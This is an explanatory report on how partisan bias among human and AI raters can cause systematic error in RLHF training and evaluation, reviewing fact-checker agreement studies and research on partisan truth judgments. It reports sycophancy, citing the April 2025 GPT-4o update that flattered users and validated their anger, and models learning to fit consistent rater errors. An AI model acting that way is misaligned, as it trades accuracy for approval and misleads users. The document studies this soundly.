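# Evaluator partisanship as a source of systematic error in AI oversight

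## What is partisan error, and why does it matter for overseeing AI?

Partisan error is the part of an evaluator's mistakes about facts that depends on whether a claim favours the evaluator's political side. An evaluator, or rater, is anyone who judges a claim or the output of an AI system. Evaluators are usually paid workers or ordinary users, but sometimes another AI model is used in place of a person. Companies train and test AI systems partly on these judgments, including judgments of whether an answer is true. If evaluators are too quick to accept claims that favour their party and too slow to accept claims that reflect badly on it, a system that learns from them may acquire the same bias, and collecting more of their judgments will not remove it.

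### How human judgments enter an AI system

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing, which makes it fluent but not yet useful. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a large model that has had only this training is given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It produces the right name, then drifts into the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

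Developers turn a language model into an assistant using human feedback, meaning people's ratings of model outputs or their choices between them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks the usual procedure into four steps. First, people rank several outputs against some standard, such as which is least harmful. If several people ranked the same outputs, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority. A second model, the reward model, then learns from these rankings to score any output. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce more outputs that the reward model scores highly.

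The third step matters because raters see only a small fraction of what a model could write, and the reward model scores the rest. It applies whatever pattern it has found in the raters' choices to questions that no rater saw. It also learns from comparisons, and as Lambert points out, the preferred answer is often just the better of the two and need not be correct.

People also help test finished systems. In the 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes hiring workers through outside platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". AI models now do a good deal of the rating as well, largely because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgment costs a dollar or more and an AI one costs less than a cent. But people or companies still choose the instructions for these AI judges and decide whether their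 ratings look right.

### Facts, tastes and values

Some of what raters judge has no right answer. Lambert contrasts asking which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better with asking who the president is. Disagreement about the poems is information about what different people like. Other disagreements come from values rather than taste. Two people can accept every fact about masks and infection and still disagree on whether a school should require masks, because they weigh safety and liberty differently.

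A contested claim is a factual claim that has a right answer in principle but on which political camps disagree. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19, including that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones. Researchers can measure this difference, but people's broader views of the pandemic may still influence how they answer. This may affect not only sceptics but also people who rightly believe that masks work, since they may resist the claim that one kind works less well.

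The distinction changes what a developer should want from raters. Coyne separates three roles for them. They may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence, either about a fact or about what the community thinks. Or they may have some authority to settle how a system should behave, as a small legislature would. Authority makes sense for values, where the main aim is a representative sample. It makes no sense for the cloth mask claim, where a rater's opinion counts only to the extent that it is accurate, because a vote can't change how much a mask blocks.

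One click can combine all of this. Coyne quotes the instructions for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, which asked raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". He notes that a rater could not tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or personal judgment. A rater who prefers one of two answers about immigration and crime may be responding to its accuracy, its tone or its politics, and the recorded choice is the same in each case.

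In July 2025 President Trump signed an order barring US federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" (Fortune, 2025). Whoever applies this rule has to decide whether an answer is inaccurate or merely unwelcome, and they may well be partisan themselves.

### Random and systematic error

A bathroom scale that wobbles might show a kilogram too much one morning and a kilogram too little the next, but the average of a month's readings will be close to your true weight. If the scale also reads two kilograms heavy every time, averaging will still even out the wobble, but the result will be about two kilograms too high. The wobble is random error, and the constant excess is systematic error, or bias.

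For the average of *n* independent readings, the expected squared error is

b² + σ²/n,

where b is the bias that all readings share and σ² is the variance of a single reading around its own mean. With a bias of 2 and a variance of 1, one reading has an expected squared error of 5, and a hundred readings bring it down to 4.01. More data shrinks the second term and leaves the first alone.

Majority votes behave in much the same way. Suppose 101 raters judge a true-or-false claim independently, each with a 60% chance of being right. Their majority is right about 98% of the time. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem, which Coyne cites as a possible defence of majority votes on factual questions. Now suppose that all 101 raters belong to one party and the false answer favours their party, so each has only a 40% chance of being right. The majority is then wrong about 98% of the time.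 Adding more raters would make the majority more accurate in the first case but less accurate in the second.

Actual ratings contain both random and systematic error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found a rater who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which is close to purely random error. They also found that, in a dataset of harm ratings on a 100-point scale, inconsistent raters scored content as less harmful than consistent raters did, by about 13 points on average. Dropping the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority judgment on 18.6% of prompts. This is not evidence of partisan error, because ideology explained almost none of the inconsistency and the ratings concerned harm, not truth. But it does show that error that looks like carelessness can be systematic.

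*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a proposal for auditing preference data, draws on earlier research to note that differences between raters' labels often have structure, and that training can amplify flaws in a learned reward. Structure matters because a model can learn the rule behind a consistent mistake, and random mistakes have no such rule. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes how consistent errors give models an incentive to fit them. Its main example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated view at the expense of accuracy. However, a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels copies only some of the weaker model's errors.

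In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, and such ratings can favour agreeable answers. The company blamed a combination of changes, not the ratings alone. Testing with users failed in the same direction, so more ratings of the same kind would hardly have exposed the fault. The small group of users who tried the model before launch seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt that something was off. OpenAI sided with the users and launched it, then began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished.

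Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback is biased but has little noise. That seems reasonable when a large and varied pool of people judges clarity or tone. On contested claims, whether the rule holds depends on who is in the pool, because raters who share a party have a reason to make the same errors.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Developers use agreement between raters as a sign of quality because it is easy to compute and the correct answer is often unavailable. But raters who share the same error will agree with each other and still be wrong. Coyne reports that OpenAI, when choosing raters for InstructGPT, counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. That is a sensible way to find people who will apply the researchers' standards, but it would also pass along any errors the researchers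 made.

A single rater can likewise be perfectly consistent and still measure the wrong thing. One person may read "helpful" as informative and another as comforting, and Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks will not catch this.

The gap between agreement and accuracy gets harder to see as AI systems come to know more than the people judging them. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise such systems. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave participants long answers from GPT-4, told them that the model was right most but not all of the time, and let them check its answers online. The participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. The experiment did not involve political party, but evaluators who cannot settle a political question by checking will probably rely on their prior beliefs.

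Contested claims pose a further difficulty because the reference answer is itself a human verdict, meaning the category a fact-checker assigns to a claim, such as "false" or "half true". The COVID-19 answers that Rahman and colleagues used came from experts who checked each claim against scientific articles, which is about as good a standard as one could hope for. Political claims seldom have a comparable literature, and professional fact-checkers sometimes disagree. So "accurate" lay raters in a study are usually those who matched the fact-checkers. A match is good evidence if the fact-checkers are right and their errors have a different source from the raters' errors.

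### The measures

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Its weakness is that raters who use one category most of the time will often agree by luck. Kappa corrects for this. Take two fact-checkers who each call 80 of 100 claims false, and who agree on 80 of them:

| | Checker B: false | Checker B: true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A: false | 70 | 10 | 80 |
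| Checker A: true | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If each had handed out verdicts at random in those proportions, both would say "false" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the claims and both would say "true" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values mean worse than chance. The low kappa here reflects real disagreement, since the checkers agreed on only 10 of the 30 claims that at least one of them called true. If each checker had called half the claims false, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6, so kappas from studies with very different mixes of claims are hard to compare. Cohen's kappa, the version used above, handles two raters, and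 Fleiss' kappa handles more. Coyne adds that such measures suit questions of fact, where raters should converge, but not preferences, where there is no reason to expect them to.

When raters give scores instead of categories, researchers often report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It does not measure whether one set is higher overall. If one rater scores every claim two points below another, their correlation is 1 even though they never give the same score.

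Area under the curve (AUC) suits the common case where lay people score claims and fact-checkers label them true or false. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and scores that rank every true claim above every false one would give 1.

Truth discernment is how much more often a person accepts true claims than false ones. It differs from freedom from partisan error, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a rater accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones when the claims are congenial (favouring the rater's side), but 60% and 20% respectively when they favour the other side. Discernment is 40 points in both cases, and with equal numbers of true and false claims, the error rate is 30% in both. The rater still accepts congenial claims 20 points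 more often, whether or not they are true. This gap is the partisan error, and an overall accuracy score does not show it.

How much partisan error matters for overseeing AI depends on how large it is compared with ordinary ignorance and carelessness, whether it reaches trained models or gets lost among the many other things that shape them, and what reduces it. It might be reduced by changing the evaluator's task, giving the evaluator help from an AI system, or combining judgments in a better way. Most of the evidence on human judgment comes from the United States, which has two large parties and where raters mostly identify with one or the other, so the size of the effect may well differ in countries with several parties.

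## How often do fact-checking organisations agree?

Fact-checking organisations seldom contradict each other outright, but they often disagree about how wrong a claim is. Researchers usually grade lay evaluators against a fact-checker's verdict, so they can mark an evaluator down for a judgment that another fact-checker would share, and may mistake that disagreement for partisan error.

Four American organisations appear in most of the research. PolitiFact uses six ratings: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire, which is for claims that are both false and ridiculous. The Washington Post's Fact Checker gives one to four Pinocchios, from a shading of the facts up to a "whopper". Snopes, which specialises in internet rumours, has a five-point scale from True to False and extra labels such as Satire and Miscaptioned. FactCheck.org explains what is wrong with a claim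 but doesn't rate it. Because these systems differ, researchers have to decide which ratings are equivalent before they can measure agreement.

### Campaign advertisements

The highest agreement comes from studies of political advertising. Amazeen (2012), in *Blind Spots*, split the 285 television ads of the 2008 US general election into 2,948 claims. FactCheck.org and PolitiFact had both rated 44 of them. Amazeen counted the two organisations as agreeing if both called a claim true or both found something wrong with it, however minor. By that rule they agreed on 39 of the 44, or 89%.

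But 38 of those 39 agreements were that a claim was inaccurate, and only one was that a claim was true. With so few true claims, kappa depends on how one treats four of the five disagreements, in which PolitiFact found a claim partly wrong and FactCheck.org thought the matter too unclear to call. If "unclear" counts as a separate verdict, Amazeen's numbers give a kappa of about 0.26. Without those four claims, kappa is about 0.66. I would not rely on either figure, and the 89% is no more reliable.

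The fifth disagreement was over an ad that contrasted Sarah Palin, the Republican vice-presidential candidate, with Barack Obama and said Palin "took on oil producers". PolitiFact considered the statement by itself and rated it true. FactCheck.org called it misleading because Obama had tried to take on oil producers too. Neither organisation disputed Palin's record, but they differed over whether to judge the sentence or the impression the ad left.

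Agreement also falls to 77% if PolitiFact's Mostly True counts as true, because FactCheck.org had called several of those claims misleading or distorted. Amazeen told Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, that she ignored degrees of inaccuracy because her earlier work had found little correspondence between PolitiFact's scale and the Post's. FactCheck.org's Brooks Jackson told her that there was no objective way to weigh one falsehood against another, and asked how many exaggerations about a summer job would equal one false accusation about Medicare.

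Amazeen's *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) again reported high consistency. An American Press Institute table, *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns*, covers 53 claims from 2008 and 97 from 2012, and shows agreement of 95% to 100% for every combination of FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and the Post. The table probably also treats all inaccuracy as one category, in which case it has the same weakness as the 89% figure.

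### Topics instead of claims

In *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics* (2015), Marietta, Barker and Bowser compared what three fact-checking sites had published on whether climate change is real, how much influence racism has and what effects the national debt has. They found that the sites differed substantially in both the questions they asked and the answers they gave. According to Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, the sites agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the debt, and only PolitiFact had dealt with racism.

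Marietta and colleagues compared coverage of a topic, whereas Amazeen compared verdicts on the same claim. Two sites can check different statements about the debt, rate them correctly, and still leave readers with different ideas of how serious the debt is. Marietta and colleagues' result therefore shows that a reader with a broad political question may get different answers from different sites, but not that fact-checkers give conflicting verdicts on the same claim.

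Some of these broad questions may also have no answer that a fact-checker can supply. The size of the national debt is a matter of record, but its consequences depend on forecasts and disputed economics. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, a reply to Amazeen, Uscinski (2015) separates verifiable facts from claims about the future and contestable claims about causes.

### The middle of the scale

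Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact and the Post level by level. The sample was 1,178 PolitiFact articles and 325 Post articles, published between September 2013 and November 2016, on statements by the 2016 presidential candidates. Two people compared the articles' titles by hand and found 77 statements that both organisations had checked.

Lim describes the overlap as about one statement in ten, which fits the numbers if one counts both articles in each pair (154 out of 1,503). The 77 statements that both organisations checked were 6.5% of PolitiFact's output but 24% of the Post's, because PolitiFact published more.

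To compare the ratings, Lim put both organisations on a five-point scale. In the abstract of the paper's 2017 draft, which the blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), Lim reported a kappa of 0.52 and called this much lower than social scientists accept when they code data. According to the advocacy outlet The Washington Stand, the published kappa is slightly lower, at 0.47, and the two organisations gave identical ratings to 49 of the 77 statements. Wikipedia's article *Fact checking* adds that another 22 had close ratings, so 92% were the same or close. This is compatible with a kappa of 0.47 because kappa, in its basic form, treats ratings one step apart as disagreeing just as much as True and False.

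The organisations agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less well on statements in the Half True to Mostly False range.

The draft drew headlines for a different number, the 14 of 70 statements that it said had received "completely opposite" ratings. Poynter showed that the number was this high because Lim had split the five-point scale in two, with Half True and Two Pinocchios on the true side and everything worse on the false side. A claim that PolitiFact rated Mostly False and the Post gave Two Pinocchios therefore counted as false for one and true for the other. On the original scale, no statement received True from one organisation and either of the two lowest ratings from the other.

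PolitiFact's editor, Angie Holan, called the matching itself "overly rigid". In her view, One Pinocchio could correspond to Mostly True or Half True, and Two Pinocchios to Half True or Mostly False. Holan had an interest in the outcome, but Amazeen, who worked for neither organisation, also thought that the scales did not correspond. However, letting each rating match two ratings on the other scale would increase measured agreement whether or not the organisations saw the claim in the same way.

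The objection also explains only part of the disagreement. Poynter counted 15 statements that fell on opposite sides of Lim's dividing line, and seven had neighbouring ratings. The other eight, about one in nine of the 71 statements in the draft, must have been at least two steps apart. A flexible reading of Pinocchios would not remove all of these disagreements.

### One contradiction in 749

Matching claims by hand limits researchers to small samples, so Lee and colleagues automated it. They collected 11,639 fact-checks from Snopes and 10,710 from PolitiFact, published between January 2016 and August 2022. Their software compared the words in each pair of claims, giving more weight to rare words, and treated two claims as the same if their similarity was at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. It matched 749 of the Snopes claims (6.4%) to a PolitiFact claim.

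Of these 749 pairs, 521 (69.6%) had identical ratings, after the researchers had merged PolitiFact's Pants on Fire with False. When they also merged Mostly True with True and Mostly False with False, 556 pairs (74.2%) agreed. They then read the 228 pairs with different ratings and sorted them by cause:

| Reason for the different ratings | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Snopes has labels that PolitiFact lacks | 98 |
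| The organisations focused on different parts of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar, but the key fact was different | 57 |
| Snopes said Unproven and PolitiFact said False, because of timing | 13 |
| Real contradiction | 1 |

The paper's main finding, that the two organisations contradicted each other once in 749 cases, depends completely on the sorting, and some of the reasons for the sorting are better than others.

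The 57 pairs with different key facts do not belong in the comparison. In one pair, Snopes rated True the claim that five people died in the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, while PolitiFact rated False the claim that only one person died that day. These findings are compatible even though the ratings are opposite. Most of the 98 differences in labelling are not real disagreements either, since a photograph with a false caption can reasonably be labelled Miscaptioned or False.

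Some ratings also differ for the innocent reason that they were published at different times. When a rumour spread that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack, Snopes rated it Unproven. Three days later PolitiFact rated it False and cited the Snopes article. Fact-checkers read each other's work, so matching verdicts are not always independent.

I find the 59 differences in focus harder to set aside. One concerned a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay raise. Both organisations found that salaries had not changed since 2009, but Snopes rated the claim False, while PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because the budgets for members' offices had gone up. This is a small disagreement about the rating, but an ordinary reliability study would count it. The single "real" contradiction is much the same kind of disagreement. Ben Carson, later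 a Republican presidential candidate, had written that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose his citizenship. Snopes took this to be about immigrants and PolitiFact thought it could include any American, so one rated a claim about Carson's words Mostly True and the other rated it Mostly False.

If we drop the 57 false matches, accept the explanations about labels and timing, and count differences in focus as disagreements, the organisations agreed on 632 of 692 claims, or 91%. That seems to me a fairer summary than 70% or 99.9%.

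The 91% figure may be too high, because the researchers checked by hand only the pairs that disagreed. When they tested the software on Lim's hand-matched statements, a quarter of the matches it proposed were wrong. At that rate, about 187 of the 749 pairs would be false matches. The researchers found 57, which leaves about 130 among the 521 agreements, where two different claims happened to get the same rating. Removing all 187 would leave 391 identical ratings out of 562, or 70%, the same as the raw figure. The 91% would fall to about 89%.

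### How false is false?

Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, compared PolitiFact's and The Washington Post's fact-checks of Donald Trump during his first term. The Post had tried to log every false or misleading statement Trump made as president, and its database reached 30,573 entries. The researchers took 513 of his statements that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse and searched for each in the Post's database, using the wording, the topic and a date within three days. They found 77.4% of them.

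They attribute the missing 22.6% to selection, meaning that the Post had not checked those statements. But some of the gaps may reflect disagreement, because the database contains only statements that the Post considered false or misleading. A statement that the Post had examined and found acceptable would also be missing. Statements that PolitiFact rated Half True were missing 35% of the time, against about 20% for each of the lower ratings. This is what one would expect if the Post had found some of the half-truths acceptable, though it may also have considered them less worth logging.

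The researchers compared PolitiFact's ratings with the Washington Post's Pinocchios for 109 statements and found a correlation of 0.45, so one organisation's rating accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other's. The sample contains no true statements, and a narrow range usually lowers a correlation, so 0.45 probably understates how strongly the two scales would correlate across all claims. The organisations agreed almost perfectly on Pants on Fire statements, but the Pinocchios given to half-truths looked close to random. For example, Trump's boast of having won environmental awards got Four Pinocchios from the Post and Half True from PolitiFact, which noted an award for donating land in New York State.

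Markowitz and colleagues found almost no conflict on the simpler question of whether a statement was true or false. Of 64 Trump statements that PolitiFact rated True or Mostly True, the Post's database listed one as false or misleading. In a separate random sample of 100 PolitiFact checks, FactCheck.org had covered 21 and Snopes had covered eight of those 21, and neither contradicted PolitiFact. This is reassuring, but no contradictions in 21 cases is still compatible with a true contradiction rate as high as 13%.

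### Why the studies seem to conflict

The studies disagree less about fact-checkers than their conclusions suggest. They mostly used different definitions of agreement:

| Study | Claims compared | What counted as agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazeen | 44 | Both found some inaccuracy, or both found none | 89% |
| Lim | 77 | Same level on a five-point scale | 64%, kappa 0.47 |
| Lee and colleagues | 749 | Same rating | 69.6% |
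| Lee and colleagues | 749 | No contradiction after manual review | 99.9% |
| Markowitz and colleagues | 109 | Ratings of severity rise and fall together | Correlation 0.45 |

Merging categories can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so percentage agreement on a collapsed scale is always at least as high as on the full one. The size of any increase depends on where the researchers divide the scale. Amazeen divided it just below True, which put nearly every claim on the same side. Lim's draft divided it in the middle, where the organisations differ most, and still found agreement on 79% of statements.

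Agreement rates also depend on the mix of claims. Fact-checkers mainly check statements that sound wrong, and Lee and colleagues found that only 11% of PolitiFact's verdicts and 29% of Snopes's were True or Mostly True. If you drew one verdict at random from each archive, the two would agree about 67% of the time on whether the claim was at least mostly true. An agreement rate in the seventies is therefore less impressive than it sounds, and kappa can be low even when contradictions are rare.

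Measured agreement also depends on which claims are compared. FactCheck.org usually stops work on a claim once it appears to be true. If PolitiFact has rated the same claim false, the two organisations disagree, but researchers have no second article to compare. This would make measured agreement too high. But fixed samples can be harder to judge than the claims that organisations choose for themselves. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), three professional fact-checkers all rated the same 207 news articles and had a kappa of only 0.38, as The Washington Stand reports.

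Most political claims are checked by at most one organisation, and many are never checked at all. The Duke Reporters' Lab, in *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny*, found that fact-checkers had covered the holders of 47 of 7,386 state legislative seats. Checks by a second organisation may be getting rarer. The lab's *2026 census* (2026) notes that Meta ended its US fact-checking programme in early 2025, and that more than a third of the fact-checkers in an international survey had cut staff in the previous year. The claims in the agreement studies above all date from 2022 or earlier, before these changes.

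### Which verdicts are dependable?

Verdicts are most dependable on specific, plainly false claims that the available evidence can settle. Different organisations nearly always reach the same answer on these claims, even though they use different rating scales. Verdicts on plainly true claims are probably dependable too, since Lim found good agreement at both ends of the scale, but there is less evidence because fact-checkers publish so few of these verdicts.

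Half True and Mostly False are much weaker as reference answers. They indicate that something is wrong with a claim, but don't reliably indicate how much. A researcher who converts them into "true" or "false" to score lay evaluators will introduce errors that come from the conversion, not from the evaluators. A developer who used them as true-or-false labels for training or testing a model would introduce the same errors. It would be better to keep these claims as a separate category, or to score evaluators on them only after several fact-checkers have rated each one.

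When a claim's meaning is disputed, as with the one about Carson, someone needs to make the wording precise before a verdict can mean anything. I don't think a fact-checker's rating should ever serve as the right answer for predictions or broad claims about causes, such as what the national debt will do to the economy.

Uscinski argues that a shared political bias could lead fact-checkers to agree, so their agreement that a claim is false doesn't prove that it is. Bias is a less likely explanation for agreement on plain falsehoods than on half-truths, however, because anyone can easily check a plain falsehood. But plain falsehoods are also the easiest claims for evaluators to judge. A study that uses only these claims will have sound reference answers, but it may miss the partisan error that appears when the evidence leaves more room for judgment.

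## How much does party shape what ordinary people judge to be true?

Americans judge about two in three news headlines correctly, and they are more likely to believe headlines that favour their own party. The largest body of evidence is *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024), which pooled the raw data from 31 US experiments. In these, 11,561 people made 256,337 judgments about whether headlines were true. The false headlines came mostly from fact-checking organisations and the true ones from mainstream news, so the true and false labels probably avoid the unreliable middle of the fact-checkers' scales. Participants were right 68% of the time, with almost no difference between true and false headlines.

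An accuracy score mixes two things that signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgments, keeps apart. One is how well a person separates true from false. The other is how convincing a headline has to be before the person calls it true. Gawronski, Ng and Luke, in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, measure them as

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

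where H is the share of true headlines that a person accepts, F is the share of false headlines that they accept, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0. A higher d′ means better discernment and a higher c means more scepticism. Partisan bias is c for uncongenial headlines minus c for congenial ones.

The rater in the earlier example accepted 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones when they were congenial, but 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones otherwise. d′ is about 1.1 in both cases. The threshold c is −0.29 for congenial claims and 0.29 for the rest, a partisan bias of 0.59.

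In the pooled experiments, congeniality also raised people's tendency to answer "true", by 0.29 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.37). This was the largest of the seven effects in Sultan and colleagues' main model, ahead of age, education and party itself, though the ranking depends on how each factor is scaled. The effect on discernment, the ability to tell true news from false, was 0.10, and its interval included zero. So people seem to judge congenial news about as skilfully as other news, but call it true more readily.

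Gawronski and colleagues found a strong partisan bias even when headlines were shown without their sources. In their first experiment, 185 Democrats and Republicans judged 60 headlines. Half of the headlines were true, and half favoured Democrats while the other half favoured Republicans. The published statistics imply that the average bias was about 1.2 times the standard deviation of bias across participants. If bias follows a bell curve, nearly nine in ten participants leaned towards their own side.

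The researchers asked another 188 people whether they would share each headline online. Whether a headline was true affected their answers much less, but their partisan bias was about as strong. This may matter for human feedback, because choosing the answer you prefer is perhaps closer to sharing than to fact-checking.

Another group reported an even larger role for politics. According to PsyPost's *Troubling study shows politics can trump truth to a surprising degree*, a headline's political fit had 1.4 to 2.2 times as much effect as its actual truth on how true people thought it was. Stanford University's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth* adds that people were more likely to disbelieve uncomfortable true news than to accept comforting false news. But the ratio depends on which headlines researchers choose. It will be high if the falsehoods are subtle and the headlines are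 strongly slanted, and low if the falsehoods are absurd.

### When a lean changes the verdict

Partisan bias can have little effect on a single rater's accuracy. The rater in the example is wrong 30% of the time, but an unbiased rater with the same discernment would still be wrong 29% of the time, so nearly all the rater's mistakes come from not knowing the answer.

The bias can do far more damage in a majority vote of raters from one party, especially on claims that already divide people fairly evenly. Suppose that 45% of people would accept a certain false claim if it had no political slant. If slant shifts their thresholds by 0.29 in either direction, as in the example, 57% of the party the claim favours will accept it, as will 34% of the other party. A majority vote of 101 independent raters from the favoured party would then be wrong about 91% of the time, while a majority vote of the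 other party would almost never be wrong. But if only 20% of people would have accepted the claim without the slant, the same shift leaves both majorities correct.

### Are both parties equally biased?

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 US experiments with 18,815 participants in total. Each experiment asked liberals and conservatives to evaluate nearly identical material that either supported or challenged their politics. In one from 1979, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about invented studies of whether it deters murder, which used the same methods but had different results. Participants rated the research more highly when they liked the result. In another, Democrats and Republicans read the same welfare policy, which the researchers attributed to one party or the other.

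The average bias, expressed as a correlation, was 0.245. At that level, a randomly chosen rating of congenial material would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of uncongenial material about 64% of the time, where 50% would mean no bias. The figure was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, and the average difference within studies was only 0.009.

There are two reasons to be careful with the overall figure. Unpublished studies showed about half as much bias as published ones (0.139 against 0.266), although the standard statistical check found no sign of missing null results. Also, 35 of the 51 experiments used material such as policy proposals or politicians' conduct, where approval is partly a matter of values. The other 16 used scientific information, so they came closer to testing judgments of fact, and their average bias was similar, at 0.268.

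Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, rejected the conclusion that the two sides are equally biased. They argued that researchers had chosen the topics and materials for other purposes, in ways that tended to avoid differences between liberals and conservatives. They also argued that it makes no sense to discuss bias without a standard of accuracy, and that other research finds intellectual virtues more common among liberals. They denied that the experiments measured an irrational bias, since a reasonable person evaluates new information in light of what they already believe.

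Ditto and colleagues (2019), in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, replied that the topics included abortion, gun control, immigration, global warming and many other central disputes. They also pointed out that two groups with equally strong preferences need not be equally biased. For example, Democrats could have judged the welfare policy by its content while Republicans followed the party label, and the experiments would have detected the difference.

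The evidence supports Ditto and colleagues on the narrower question of how far each side favours its own. Sultan and colleagues also found no credible difference between Democrats and Republicans in the effect of congeniality. But Republicans were worse at separating true headlines from false ones, by 0.42 on the d′ scale, which gives Baron and Jost some support on accuracy. The two findings are compatible because a person can be better informed than their opponents and just as partial.

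The accuracy gap between the parties may not carry over to the people who rate AI systems. In a separate analysis, participants recruited through the crowdsourcing platform MTurk outperformed those from another platform, Lucid, by 0.60, which is larger than the party gap. A developer's choice of platform could matter more for its raters' discernment than their politics.

The difference in bias between conservatives and liberals also varies widely between studies, even though their averages are equal. Ditto and colleagues estimate that the true difference in any one study could plausibly be anywhere from −0.175 to 0.175. A rating pool with equal numbers from each party may therefore still favor one side on a particular topic, even if the parties are equally biased overall.

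These results are all American, and the main experiments left out Independents. *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill* applied the same method to 19,037 people in 19 European and American countries, but it used claims for and against Russia, and leaning towards one side in a foreign war is not quite the same as loyalty to a party. People who got their news through messaging apps had lower discernment and stronger biases.

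### Three explanations of a partisan gap

Motivated reasoning is reasoning biased by a wish to reach a particular conclusion. A motivated rater might look for flaws in a study with unwelcome findings but accept a welcome one that has the same flaws.

The second explanation is that Democrats and Republicans start with different beliefs, perhaps because they have read different news, and judge each new claim sensibly in light of those beliefs. The third is that some people call a claim true to show support for their side without believing it, which is easy to do in a survey with no penalty for wrong answers.

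Under the second explanation, people can reach opposite verdicts without any faulty reasoning. By Bayes' theorem, the correct way to revise a belief is to convert the initial probability, or prior, into odds and multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Suppose one rater gives a claim a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, and both see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the claim. The first rater's odds rise from 4:1 to 12:1, a probability of 12/13, or 0.92. The second rater's odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 3/7, or 0.43. If asked for a verdict, the first rater says "true" and the second says "false", although both moved towards the claim by the right amount.

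If the claim is true, the second rater's answer is still an error. When priors follow party lines it is a partisan error, and a reward model trained on the labels would receive the same wrong answer as it would from a motivated rater. The difference shows up when the raters see more evidence. The last column of this table adds someone who also starts at 0.2 but discounts the unwelcome evidence, treating a likelihood ratio of 3 as if it were 1.2:

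| Independent pieces of evidence | Prior 0.8 | Prior 0.2 | Prior 0.2, discounts evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.30 |

Two pieces are enough to bring the sceptical but fair rater round. The rater who discounts them would need eight.

In their reply to Baron and Jost, Ditto and colleagues relied on the distinction between a person's final belief and their rating of the evidence. Under Bayes' theorem, a prior should affect the final belief, but the theorem gives no reason for it to affect how strong the evidence is. Someone who rated evidence purely by whether it matched their beliefs could never learn that they were wrong. Ditto and colleagues had therefore left out experiments that measured only people's general opinions after they saw new material, and kept those that asked about the material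 itself.

This is a good reply to the simplest version of the objection, but not to a subtler one. A reader can rate identical methods differently without any wishful thinking, because readers often can't tell whether a study is sound, and its result is evidence about that. Suppose a reader thinks a gun ban is 80% likely to reduce crime and a particular study is 50% likely to be sound. Sound studies reach the right answer 90% of the time, and unsound ones do so 50% of the time. If the study finds that the ban works, the reader should raise the probability that the study is sound to 60%. If it finds the opposite, the reader should lower that probability to 34%.

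Beliefs about sources can have the same effect. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* describes research in which conservatives and liberals each rated misinformation from their own side's sources as more accurate. Differences in how credible people found the sources partly explained this.

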